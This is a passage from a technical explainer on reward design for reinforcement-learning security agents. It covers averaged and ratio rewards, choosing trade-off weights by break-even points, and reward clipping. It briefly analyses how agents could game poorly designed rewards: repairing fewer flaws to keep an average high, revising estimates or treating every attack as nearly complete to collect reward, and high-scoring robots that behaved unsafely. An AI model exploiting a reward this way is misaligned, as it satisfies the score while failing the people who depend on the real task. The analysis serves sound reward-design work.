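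The optimiser has the same problem. An average can never be higher than the highest score in the group, so the optimiser can always do as well as possible by picking a single top-scoring flaw that fits into the time. If several flaws tie for the top score, picking all of them is just as good as picking one, but no better. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found 198 flaws sharing one CVSS score at the top of a ranking, and the same flaw on several similar machines could easily get the same Deep VULMAN score.

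The system selected many flaws in the experiments, so Hore and colleagues may have used a condition that the paper doesn't state, such as a minimum number of repairs or a rule that the optimiser must fill the allotted time. Either would change the optimiser's choice, but under the time rule the agent could still allot only 60 minutes.

Over a month, the agent could also spread the work out to keep each week's average high. Take the same twenty flaws, with no new arrivals and no discounting:

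| Plan | Reward over four weeks | Critical flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| Five repairs a week | 1.509 | 0 |
| One repair a week | 1.574 | 16 |

The slower plan scores higher because the reward contains no penalty for flaws left open. Raising the weight on staff time would increase its advantage. A designer who wanted to keep the average would need to add a penalty for open flaws large enough to outweigh the gain from doing less.

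This kind of division does appear to affect the training of language models. GRPO, a common training method, divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this penalizes long wrong answers less per word than short ones, so the model learns to favor them. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a small model trained this way, though harder questions could also explain some of the difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO but more pronounced in a related method, GSPO. These methods divide in the training algorithm, not in the reward, so the parallel with Deep VULMAN is only partial.

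### Dividing by the number of defences

Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, use a ratio and two totals. Their agent makes a single choice, within a budget, of a set of defences such as network segmentation or user training. The defences come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and ways to counter them. The set stays fixed while ten simulated adversaries attack. The defender loses if any adversary reaches its goal, and wins if all ten run out of resources first.

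The reward at each step is

r = 100 × (adversaries blocked) + coverage / (number of defences + 1) + 1,000 if the defender wins.

Coverage measures how many attack techniques the defences address and how well they work against the techniques adversaries try. Dividing it by the number of defences plus one is meant to discourage the agent from picking defences indiscriminately, but it can also penalise adding a useful one. If two defences have a combined coverage of 60, the term is worth 60 / 3 = 20. If a third adds 15, the term falls to 75 / 4 = 18.75. The third defence would have to add more than 20 to raise the term.

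This probably matters much less than the average does in Deep VULMAN, because the rest of the reward is much larger. The third defence loses 1.25 points per step, while blocking one more adversary earns 100. Blocking one extra attack every 80 steps would offset that loss.

The balance between the rewards for blocking and winning is more questionable. Blocking all ten adversaries for one step earns 1,000, as much as winning. The discount factor is 0.9, so blocking all of them forever would be worth 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. An adversary spends its resources only when an attack succeeds, so a perfect defence would never win. The paper gives no limit on the number of steps, so under the stated rules such an episode would never end.

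Real episodes in the simulator were far from this extreme. In the main comparison of different versions, they lasted between 14 and 22 steps on average, and the defender usually lost. But the same imbalance can affect an episode of ordinary length, because losing carries no penalty beyond ending the supply of reward. Leaving coverage aside:

- A defender that blocks five adversaries per step and loses after twenty steps earns about 4,392.
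- A defender that blocks three per step and wins on the tenth earns about 2,341, including the discounted bonus for winning.

The reward is therefore higher for some defeats than for some victories. It also adds up blocks across adversaries, even though a single adversary can cause a loss. A defender that blocks nine adversaries and ignores the tenth receives 900 points per step until the tenth gets through.

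It is less clear how much harm this does in training. The agent can't prolong an attack after choosing its defences, and defences that block more attacks usually prevent more losses too. Huff and colleagues also judged their policies by a separate measure based on losses and spending. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent won 37.5% of the time, against 33.9% for a planner that used optimisation without learning.

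Huff and colleagues give little evidence on the choice of reward. In another set of tests, with 7,000 episodes per version, the standard agent won 2.6% of the time and an agent with "Simple Reward Shaping" won 1.1%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the full reward gives the agent more useful information, but they don't define the simpler one. Changing only the batch size (the number of examples in each training update) lowered the win rate to 1.8% in one version and 0.6% in another, drops of 0.8 and 2.0 points, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the full reward is better.

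### Adding expected attacks

A total makes more sense when its parts are quantities that can be added. Shaffer and Voicu estimate how many successful exploits an organisation should expect per day. They start with a flaw's 30-day EPSS probability and reduce it to allow for the organisation's defences. If the result is p, the daily rate, or hazard, is

h = −ln(1 − p) / 30.

If the flaws are independent, their hazards add up to the expected number of exploits per day across the network. Each possible repair then gets credit for how much it lowers that sum, with everything else held fixed. An agent would therefore earn nothing when a probability fell by itself, whereas using EPSS directly as a penalty would reward it for that drop.

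Shaffer and Voicu illustrate the method with made-up figures for an organisation of about 3,000 machines. The last column below shows the hazard removed per flaw.

| Update | Flaws closed | Hazard removed per day | Hazard removed per 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 9,515 | 14.02 | 1.47 |
| Windows | 28,887 | 10.75 | 0.37 |
| OpenSSL on edge services | 2,249 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| macOS | 3,901 | 1.23 | 0.32 |

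Ranking updates by number of vulnerabilities would put Windows first, although the Chrome update removes more hazard. Ranking by average hazard would put OpenSSL almost level with Chrome, although the Chrome update removes more than four times as much hazard in total. Ranking by total hazard best reduces expected exploits, provided the estimates are right and the updates cost about the same.

Assuming that vulnerabilities are independent can greatly overstate the total risk. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of fifteen flaws in one web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. Treating the flaws as independent gives a 26% chance that an attacker exploits at least one, while treating the framework as a single unit gives 2%. An agent rewarded according to the larger figure would spend too much time on software with many related flaws. Grouping flaws by component would reduce the error.

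The four updates in the table would together prevent about 29 exploits a day, which seems implausibly high for one organisation. The figures are invented, but the method could inflate real ones too. EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited anywhere in the world, so the sum can count the same chance again for every machine with the flaw. This may not change the ranking of two flaws on the same machine, but it could wrongly rank a flaw on a thousand laptops above one on a few servers.

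Even a correct hazard measures exploits rather than losses, so a designer can multiply it by the loss on each machine, as Jiang and colleagues multiply likelihood by business value and impact. The reward should also exclude changes to the estimates. Shaffer and Voicu treat revising the estimate of how well a defence works as one way to lower hazard. That is reasonable for a human planner, but an agent could earn reward by revising the estimate without improving the defence. The organisation's logs would often support the revision, because a defence that stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the rest looks almost perfect in its own records.

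### Ratios for ordering the work

Jiang and colleagues divide the risk from each flaw by the cost of patching it, and Shaffer and Voicu do the same with hazard when they have a cost estimate. A ratio works better for ordering a list of repairs than as a reward. A team working down the list until its time runs out will eventually reach the expensive repairs, but an agent that maximises the ratio has a reason to stop after the cheapest ones.

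Ordering by ratio can still fail when some jobs take most of the available time. Suppose a team has ten hours. One repair takes an hour and prevents a loss of 3, and another takes all ten hours and prevents a loss of 20. The short repair has the higher ratio, so the team does it first and has too little time left for the long one. The team prevents a loss of 3 when it could have prevented 20.

An optimiser that compares whole sets of repairs within the time limit avoids this mistake. Huff and colleagues use one to turn their agent's suggestions into a final plan that maximises the total value of the chosen defences within a fixed budget. But this total can count the same protection twice, because the plan adds up a separate value for every defence, whereas during training only the most effective defence against each technique adds to coverage. Two defences against the same technique can therefore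 both look worth buying, even if the second would stop almost nothing that the first lets through.

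## Setting the trade-off weights

The reward combines asset points, staff hours and open flaws, which are measured in different units. The weights set exchange rates between them, even if no one in the organisation has ever compared them.

### Turning weights into questions

The head of a security team can't easily judge whether wK should be 2. The same person can probably say whether closing a critical flaw a week earlier is worth more than four hours of staff time. If an hour costs 0.5, four hours is the break-even point, where the reward makes the two outcomes equally good. A designer can check a set of weights by working out several such points:

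1. List pairs of outcomes that the agent may have to choose between, including doing nothing.
2. Calculate the total reward for both outcomes in each pair, and find the number of hours, number of steps or probability at which the totals are equal.
3. Ask the people responsible for those outcomes whether they would accept the exchange.

The team can also start from a trade-off it would accept and work backwards to the weight. If it would spend up to twelve hours to close a critical flaw a week earlier, and an hour costs 0.5, then wK should be 12 × 0.5 = 6.

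Three weights have only two independent ratios, so a third question checks whether the answers are consistent. The answers above imply that a week with an open critical flaw is as bad as losing 6 points of asset value. If the same people say 50 points when asked directly, no set of weights can match all three answers. They may have made a mistake, or they may have been thinking of a flaw under active attack, which K counts the same as any other critical flaw.

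The check comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to published rewards for self-driving cars. Nine of the rewards the paper studied closely were described in enough detail for the calculation. The paper first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards score the crashing car higher because, relative to staying parked, the first half of the trip gains more reward than the crash loses.

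They then added a successful trip and asked how often a car could crash before the reward would rather it stayed parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

reward for staying parked = p × (reward for a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash).

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

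The same calculation works for patches that can cause an outage. Suppose that wK = 3 in the weekly example and that the reward includes a penalty of 20 for taking the database down. A successful patch earns 7 and doing nothing earns −3. If q is the chance that the patch closes the flaw but causes an outage, patching earns 7 − 20q on average, which equals −3 at q = 0.5. The agent would therefore install a patch even if it took the database down almost half the time. The penalty would have to be 1,000 to lower the break-even point to one outage in a hundred patches.

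A penalty that large could stop the agent from learning to patch at all. An untrained agent causes many outages, so it may correctly learn to leave the database alone, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues consider this objection and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. Both approaches end with the exchange rate that the organisation accepts. If the penalty is kept low permanently to make early training easier, the agent will still tolerate more outages than the organisation does, even once it is skilled enough to avoid them.

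They also suggest avoiding weights by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation already does something similar when it weighs safety measures against their cost, valuing each prevented death at $11.6 million (its figure for 2020). A security team could price staff hours and downtime fairly well. The expected loss from a break-in is much harder to estimate, so a reward in dollars may look more precise than it is. But a finance department can challenge a wrong dollar figure more easily than a wrong value of wK.

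### Break-even points in CAGE Challenge 2

The organisers of CAGE Challenge 2 give its reward in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. In simplified notation, the defender receives at every step

r = −0.1U − S − R − 10D.

U is the number of user machines the attacker fully controls, excluding one that it holds from the start and that the defender can't clean. S is the number of servers it fully controls. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The best possible total is zero.

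| What a restore might prevent | Penalty | When one restore pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds a user machine | 0.1 per step | It would have stayed more than 10 steps |
| Attacker holds a server | 1 per step | It would have stayed more than 1 step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time | The restore cuts the chance of one disruption by more than 10 percentage points |

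The first row means that restoring a user machine in the last ten steps of an episode never increases the total reward, leaving aside the risk that the attacker spreads. The competition used episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, so these ten steps are a third of the shortest episodes and a tenth of the longest.

Discounting raises the break-even point. With γ = 0.99, the intruder would have to stay 11 steps before a restore was worthwhile, and with γ = 0.95 it would have to stay 14. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for an intruder who stays forever adds up to only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the penalty for one restore. An agent trained with this discount factor would never gain by restoring a user machine just to end the penalty on that machine, however long the episode.

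The main reason to restore a user machine is that the attacker has to pass through the user zone to reach the servers. With five steps left, a restore saves 0.5 directly, so it is worthwhile if it also cuts the chance of a disruption by more than 5 percentage points. But the attacker has practically no chance of causing a disruption in that time, because it needs separate steps to find a machine's services, exploit one of them and take full control, and it has to get through an enterprise machine before it can start on the operational server. Early in an episode, the risk of spread can easily justify a restore, but the agent has to learn this from penalties that arrive many steps later, while the restore lowers the reward immediately. The trained agents described earlier restored enterprise machines much more often than user machines, which is roughly what these figures would suggest.

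The length of a step affects whether it is reasonable to weigh one restore the same as ten steps of intrusion. If a step is a minute, the agent can accept ten minutes of intrusion to avoid rebuilding somebody's computer, and few people would object. Most security teams would object if a step is an hour, because the agent could then leave an intruder in place for more than a working day. The designer therefore has to state the length of a step before anyone can judge the weights, but this information is often missing. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

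Restoring a machine is the only action that carries a direct penalty. The defender can terminate a malicious process without penalty, but this fails once the attacker has full control of the machine, so the reward favours agents that catch intruders early. Decoy services also carry no penalty, and the agent's only reason to limit them is that it can take just one action per step. On a real network, staff would have to maintain those decoys, so the designer should ask them, among others, about the weights.

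### When doing nothing scores best

Setting the cost of action too high can make an agent do nothing. In the weekly example, suppose an hour of work has a cost of 2 instead of 0.5, while wK is 1.

| Choice for the week | Reward (wC = 2, wK = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fix the critical flaw | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Fix six minor flaws | 12 − 12 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | −1 |

Doing nothing scores higher than fixing the critical flaw and the same as fixing the minor ones, and at any higher hourly cost it scores highest of all. An agent that learns to do nothing will spend no staff time and cause no outages, so it would look excellent in a report that covers only costs and complaints.

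The agent's best choice also depends on the length of the episode. Fixing the critical flaw loses 2 points once, while leaving it open loses 1 point every week, so the repair scores higher if the flaw would otherwise stay open for more than two weeks. The same weights therefore produce inaction in one-week episodes and in the last week of longer ones, but not at the start of a four-week month. If wC were 2.5, inaction would last the whole month, because the repair would score 10 − 15 = −5, against −4 for leaving the flaw open for four weeks.

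A designer can find this problem before training by calculating the total for an agent that does nothing throughout an episode. If this is higher than the total for the behaviour the organisation wants, the weights are wrong. In the one-week example with wC = 2, raising wK above 2 makes the repair worthwhile. Lowering wC would also work, but only if 2 points per hour overstates what staff time is worth. If staff are that scarce, the people responsible for the database may have to leave the flaw open for a while or find more staff.

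### When the penalty for a miss dominates

The opposite error is a penalty so large that the agent acts on the slightest suspicion. In CAGE Challenge 2, an agent should restore a suspicious machine if doing so has more than a 10% chance of preventing one disruption. If the designer raised the disruption penalty from 10 to 1,000, this break-even probability would fall to 0.1%. The agent could then restore a thousand healthy machines for each disruption it prevented and still break even, although that many restores would seriously disrupt a real network.

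In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) tested a much milder version of this trade-off. They trained agents to decide whether a program is ransomware, using data from running 1,000 ransomware samples and 1,000 harmless programs in an isolated environment. They used two rewards, both of which gave 1 point for a correct answer. One subtracted 1 point for any mistake, while the other subtracted 2 for missing ransomware and 0.5 for a false alarm.

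The second reward penalises a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, but the effective ratio is only two to one because a correct decision earns 1 point. Missing ransomware scores −2 instead of 1, a difference of 3 points, while a false alarm scores −0.5 instead of 1, a difference of 1.5. An agent that maximises this reward should raise the alarm when the probability of ransomware is above 1.5 / (1.5 + 3), or one in three. With equal penalties, the threshold would be one in two. If the penalty for a miss were 100, it would drop to about 1.5%.

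The agents shifted in the expected direction. The table shows the results for the best-performing type of agent, from three random starting points.

| Starting point | Missed ransomware: equal penalties | Missed ransomware: heavier penalty for misses | False alarms: equal penalties | False alarms: heavier penalty for misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Second | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
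| Third | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Ferdous and colleagues emphasise the first row, where misses fell by 43% and false alarms hardly rose. They chose this version for its low miss rate and good overall accuracy, so it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. In the second row, five fewer misses came with eleven more false alarms, which is a slight loss even under the new reward's weights (5 × 3 = 15 points gained, 11 × 1.5 = 16.5 lost). Across all four types of agent and all settings, the average miss rate fell from 3.0% to 2.2%. The effect is real but modest, and none of the agents came close to flagging everything.

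Half of the programs in this test were ransomware, a far higher share than on an ordinary network. Suppose a company checks a million programs, of which 100 are ransomware. At the error rates in the first row, an agent trained with the heavier penalty for misses would catch 0.6 more ransomware programs on average and raise about 2,000 more false alarms. The extra catches would add about 2 points to the reward, and the false alarms would subtract about 3,000. The heavier penalty increases the total reward only if more than about one program in seven is ransomware. An agent trained on a realistic mix would behave differently, however, and Ferdous and colleagues warn that other settings may need a different ratio.

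The justification given for the heavier penalty is the cost of an attack, which averages $1.53 million in one industry survey, while a false alarm usually means a reversible quarantine and a review by an analyst. If the review costs $50, the ratio of the two costs is about 30,000 to one. With that ratio in the reward, the agent would quarantine anything with more than about a 0.003% chance of being ransomware. The $50 figure would then be unrealistic, because analysts who face thousands of false alarms a day fall behind and start ignoring them. A single weight can't capture this because it applies the same penalty to the first false alarm and the ten-thousandth. The designer can calculate the break-even point both for a single alarm and for the volume of alarms that the weights would produce.

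### Weights that change during an attack

One fixed exchange rate may not suit every phase of an attack. Disconnecting a server because somebody has scanned it is probably excessive, while disconnecting it when data is leaving the network may be far too late. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, let the weights depend on how far the attack has progressed. At stage k, the reward is

r = αₖE − βₖλC,

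where E is how effectively the action blocks or contains the attack, C is the action's cost, and λ sets the general price of disruption. Typically α rises and β falls as the attack advances, so that the agent can respond more forcefully. The costs range from 0.01 for routine monitoring to 0.20 for blocking a malicious address and 0.40 for requiring a second login check on privileged accounts.

An action's benefit outweighs its cost when E is greater than (βₖ/αₖ)λC. With illustrative early-stage weights of α = β = λ = 1, blocking an address needs an effect greater than 0.20. If α is 2 and β is 0.5 at a late stage, with λ unchanged, the threshold falls to 0.05. The people responsible for the network therefore have to approve a separate threshold for each stage.

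Such weights can also give the agent a reason to wait. If it can block the attack completely (E = 1) either now or later, blocking the address now earns 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, while blocking it at the late stage earns 2 − 0.10 = 1.90. With γ = 0.99, waiting scores higher even if the late stage is 80 steps away, as long as the agent can reliably stop the attack then. Penalising the attacker's progress would reduce this incentive. The designer also needs to take k from the attack script during training. If k came from the agent's own estimate of the stage, the agent could raise its reward by treating every attack as nearly complete.

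Phan and colleagues tested DeepStage on six computers, using scripted multi-stage attacks. It countered 84.7% of the attacks, beating an earlier type of learning defender by 16.2%. Since DeepStage also estimates the stage of the attack and uses a detailed graph of system activity, the comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed.

### Very large bonuses

Some designers keep the ordinary terms unchanged and add a very large reward or penalty for the outcomes that matter most. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) describes an example that Collyer and colleagues used in 2022. At each step, the defender earns a reward equal to the share of machines free of the attacker, which is at most 1. It also loses 100 points if the attacker takes a high-value machine, and gains 100 if the episode reaches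 its maximum length. The 2024 paper's own experiments leave out the 100-point terms.

Losing the high-value machine ends the episode, so the defender receives a penalty of 100 and also misses the bonus of 100. This penalises the same event twice, which Knox and colleagues list as a warning sign. In a network of ten machines, each compromised ordinary machine reduces the reward by 0.1 per step. Losing the high-value machine at the last moment therefore reduces the total reward by as much as 2,000 steps with one ordinary machine compromised.

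That sounds like an overwhelming priority, but a different pair of outcomes gives another impression. Assume that an episode lasts 100 steps:

- A defender that saves only the high-value machine and loses the other nine from the start earns 100 × 0.1 + 100 = 110.
- A defender that keeps all ten machines clean throughout earns 100 + 100 = 200.
- A defender that keeps everything clean for 99 steps and then loses the high-value machine earns 99 − 100 = −1.

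An agent maximising this reward would therefore accept up to a 45% chance of losing the high-value machine at the end if this kept the other nine clean. An organisation that can't function without that machine might find this far too lenient. The small rewards for ordinary machines add up over 100 steps, so the designer has to compare total rewards over whole episodes.

### A compromise that no weights can select

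Even with exactly the right exchange rates, a weighted sum can't select every sensible policy. Suppose there are three policies, and that higher scores are better for both security and business continuity:

| Policy | Security | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect every suspicious machine at once | 10 | 0 |
| Never interrupt a service | 0 | 10 |
| Disconnect suspicious machines only outside working hours | 4 | 4 |

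With equal weights of 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 8. Raising the security weight s helps the first policy most, and raising the continuity weight c helps the second most. The third policy scores 4(s + c), while the better of the other two scores at least 5(s + c), so the third can't score highest under any positive weights. If it scored 6 on both security and continuity, it would score highest whenever each weight was between 40% and 60% of their sum.

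As the weight on security rises, the agent jumps from never interrupting a service to disconnecting everything. No weight produces a compromise between the two, though a designer who wants one can easily conclude that the search just missed the right weight.

A good reply is that the organisation could toss a coin between the first two policies, which would average 5 on security and 5 on continuity. That beats the third policy on both, so the weighted sum seems right to reject it. This reply works if only long-run averages matter. A company that protects thousands of similar, separate sites might accept it if the people at each site did too.

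Choosing between the two policies by coin toss fails if the organisation needs a minimum level of continuity every time. A hospital that must keep its patient records available can't accept zero continuity half the time, even if the average score is 5. The average is also misleading if harm grows faster than the score falls. For example, a month without any services might bankrupt a company that could survive two months of partial service. Alternating between the policies each week doesn't necessarily help, since an attacker who gets in during an undefended week may still be there the next. An organisation might also reject the coin toss because it has to explain its decisions to customers or a regulator.

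The weighted sum wouldn't produce the coin toss by itself. With equal weights, the first policy, the second policy and every random mixture of them have the same expected total, so the reward doesn't favour an even mixture. With any other weights, one of the two policies has a higher expected total than the other and any mixture. The designer would have to add the randomisation, or use a method that doesn't rely on fixed weights.

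Knox and colleagues also question whether terms should be added at all. Success in driving may require both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision, but a sum lets more of one make up for less of the other. Patching has the same problem. If an attacker can take over a server through any one of ten equally dangerous flaws, closing nine may achieve very little, yet a sum gives the agent nine-tenths of the credit.

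### Tuning by trial and error

Designers usually choose weights by training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the driving papers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that described their process had tuned a weighted sum this way. Such tuning is hard to avoid entirely because nobody foresees every behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward when the agent's behaviour has taught the designer something about what they want. They object to changing it merely because the agent then learns better, since the weights may suit only that agent and that amount of training.

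Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, about an hour to design a reward for a very simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

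More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though each number looks reasonable by itself.

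According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that people judged how good each state was on its own, although the agent maximises a sum over time. In their study, 83% of participants reasoned this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The weights in CAGE Challenge 2 invite the same mistake. A penalty of −1 for a restore and −0.1 for each step of intrusion on a user machine looks sensible because a restore seems more disruptive than one step of intrusion, but after ten steps the intrusion penalties add up to as much as the restore. To calculate the break-even point, the designer has to add up these penalties.

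The participants also tended to fit their rewards to one training method. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard training algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A security team that changes the discount factor or the training algorithm will therefore probably need to check its weights again. However, this evidence comes from one small grid, and the problems might be better or worse in a larger task.

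A newer study suggests that designers do better when they can compare a reward directly with someone's preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and the total their weights gave each clip. Six also received a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of pairs. For example, weights that agree with the expert on 12 pairs and disagree on 3 get a score of (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

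Agents trained on rewards from the group with the score landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so it did not save much work. But the method needs no training runs while the designer is choosing weights, and a security team could apply it to pairs of recorded or simulated incidents. The pairs would have to include hard choices, such as a short outage against a long intrusion on a minor machine, because poor weights can get a perfect score if all the choices are obvious.

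Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward based on the result. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjusted the weights, which probably explains why extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

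This search can only be as good as the score that guides it. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the robots and found that some high-scoring ones behaved badly. On the walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Similarly, an automated search for weights that improve the CAGE Challenge 2 score would still be guided by a score that penalizes one restore as much as ten steps of intrusion on a user machine.

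## Scaling, clipping and normalising the reward

Training software often changes the weighted sum before the agent learns from it. It may divide every reward by some number, limit it to a fixed range, or both. Some changes only affect how easily the agent learns, while others alter the trade-offs the designer chose between asset value, cost and penalties.

### Why software rescales rewards

A modern agent's policy is usually a neural network with thousands or more adjustable numbers. Many training methods also use a network to predict the total reward that will follow from each situation. The software compares these predictions with what happened, works out how to change each number to reduce the error (the gradient), and takes a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

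Larger rewards produce larger prediction errors, and therefore larger weight updates. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show that doubling the total rewards a network has to predict can quadruple the updates to its lower layers. If the learning rate is set for small rewards, large ones can therefore destabilise the network. Lowering the rate enough to prevent this makes learning from small rewards very slow.

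Rare large values make training harder. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, but made every thousandth example 65,535. Standard training needed a low learning rate to handle the large examples, and the network hardly improved between them. Security rewards can follow the same pattern if, for example, a penalty of 1,000 for an outage arrives a few times a year among weekly rewards between −5 and 10.

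### Other things called clipping

Reward clipping replaces any reward above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. Training software also clips policy updates and gradients, so a setting called "clip" may not apply to the reward.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training method for network defence agents, clips policy updates to limit how much one update can gain from changing an action's probability, typically capping the gain at a 20% change. If the agent restores a machine with probability 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 in the same update brings no further gain. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole step when it would be too large.

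Neither changes the reward, so the policy with the highest total stays the same, but they can affect whether training finds it. *DCPO* (2025) points out that a fixed limit on policy updates restricts exploration, especially of actions the agent rarely takes. At the 20% limit, an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

### What clipping does to a weighted sum

In the weekly example with wC = 0.5 and wK = 5, the reward ranks the three choices as the organisation would. The table shows the effect of clipping the total to between −1 and 1, clipping each weighted term to that range before adding, or dividing the total by 10.

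| Choice for the week | Original reward | Total clipped | Each term clipped | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the critical flaw | 7 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0.7 |
| Fix six minor flaws | 4 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | −5 | −1 | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.5 |

With the total clipped, the agent has no reason to prefer the critical flaw to the minor ones. Raising wK doesn't help until it passes 8, whereas 2 was enough without clipping. The agent also has no reason to work quickly, because an 18-hour repair earns 10 − 9 = 1, the same as a six-hour one.

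Clipping each term makes the critical flaw the priority again, but only by giving every large term the same magnitude. Two hours of staff time now reduce the reward as much as 200 hours do. If two critical flaws are open, the penalty is 1, and it stays at 1 after the agent closes one of them. The agent also earns no more reward for fixing the minor flaws than for doing nothing.

Dividing by 10, like doubling all the weights, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but choosing the divisor is difficult. If 40 critical flaws could be open at once, the penalty could reach 200, and the designer would have to divide by about 200 to keep all rewards within the range. The gap between the two repairs would then be only 0.015, which might be too small for the agent to learn from quickly. Clipping keeps ordinary rewards at a convenient size and cuts only the extremes, but in security the organisation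 often cares most about those extremes.

The same treatment does more damage to the reward in CAGE Challenge 2.

| What happens in one step | Original reward | Total clipped | Each term clipped | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls one user machine | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Attacker controls one server | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Attacker controls three servers | −3 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 |
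| Defender restores a machine | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Attacker controls and disrupts the operational server | −11 | −1 | −2 | −1.1 |

Clipping the total gives the same penalty for losing one server, restoring one machine or suffering a disruption. An attacker normally has to control the operational server before disrupting it, so the reward is already at its limit and the disruption adds no penalty. The defender can also restore machines without further penalty at any step when the attacker holds a server.

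Clipping each term still penalises a disruption, but only as much as one restore. To break even, a restore must then cut the chance of one disruption from 100% to zero, whereas without clipping a cut of 10 percentage points is enough.

### From Atari games to security

Reward clipping became common through research on video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven Atari games, using the same network design and settings for each. Atari high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. Clipping limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games.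 They warned that it could harm performance because the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one. They tested the agents on the unclipped scores.

Their rule replaces each reward with its sign, so it also enlarges small ones. That makes little difference in most Atari games, but in CAGE Challenge 2 it would turn −0.1 into −1. A restore would then make up for its own penalty by preventing one step of intrusion on a user machine instead of ten. RLlib, a reinforcement-learning library, uses the sign rule when its "clip_rewards" setting is true, as a reply explains in *PPO.train incorrect result*, a thread on the library's support forum. A designer who expects the setting to leave −0.1 unchanged would train an agent on quite different trade-offs from the ones intended.

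van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens without clipping. They argue that a clipped agent maximises how often it scores, not how much. Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the totals that the network has to predict, and trains the network on rescaled versions of them. When the estimate changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The rewards keep their original proportions.

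Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the gradient varied by a factor of more than a million across 57 games. Clipping reduced this factor to almost 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100 (these ranges exclude the most extreme 5% of games). Clipping therefore made training easier, but Pop-Art did so without discarding the size of the rewards.

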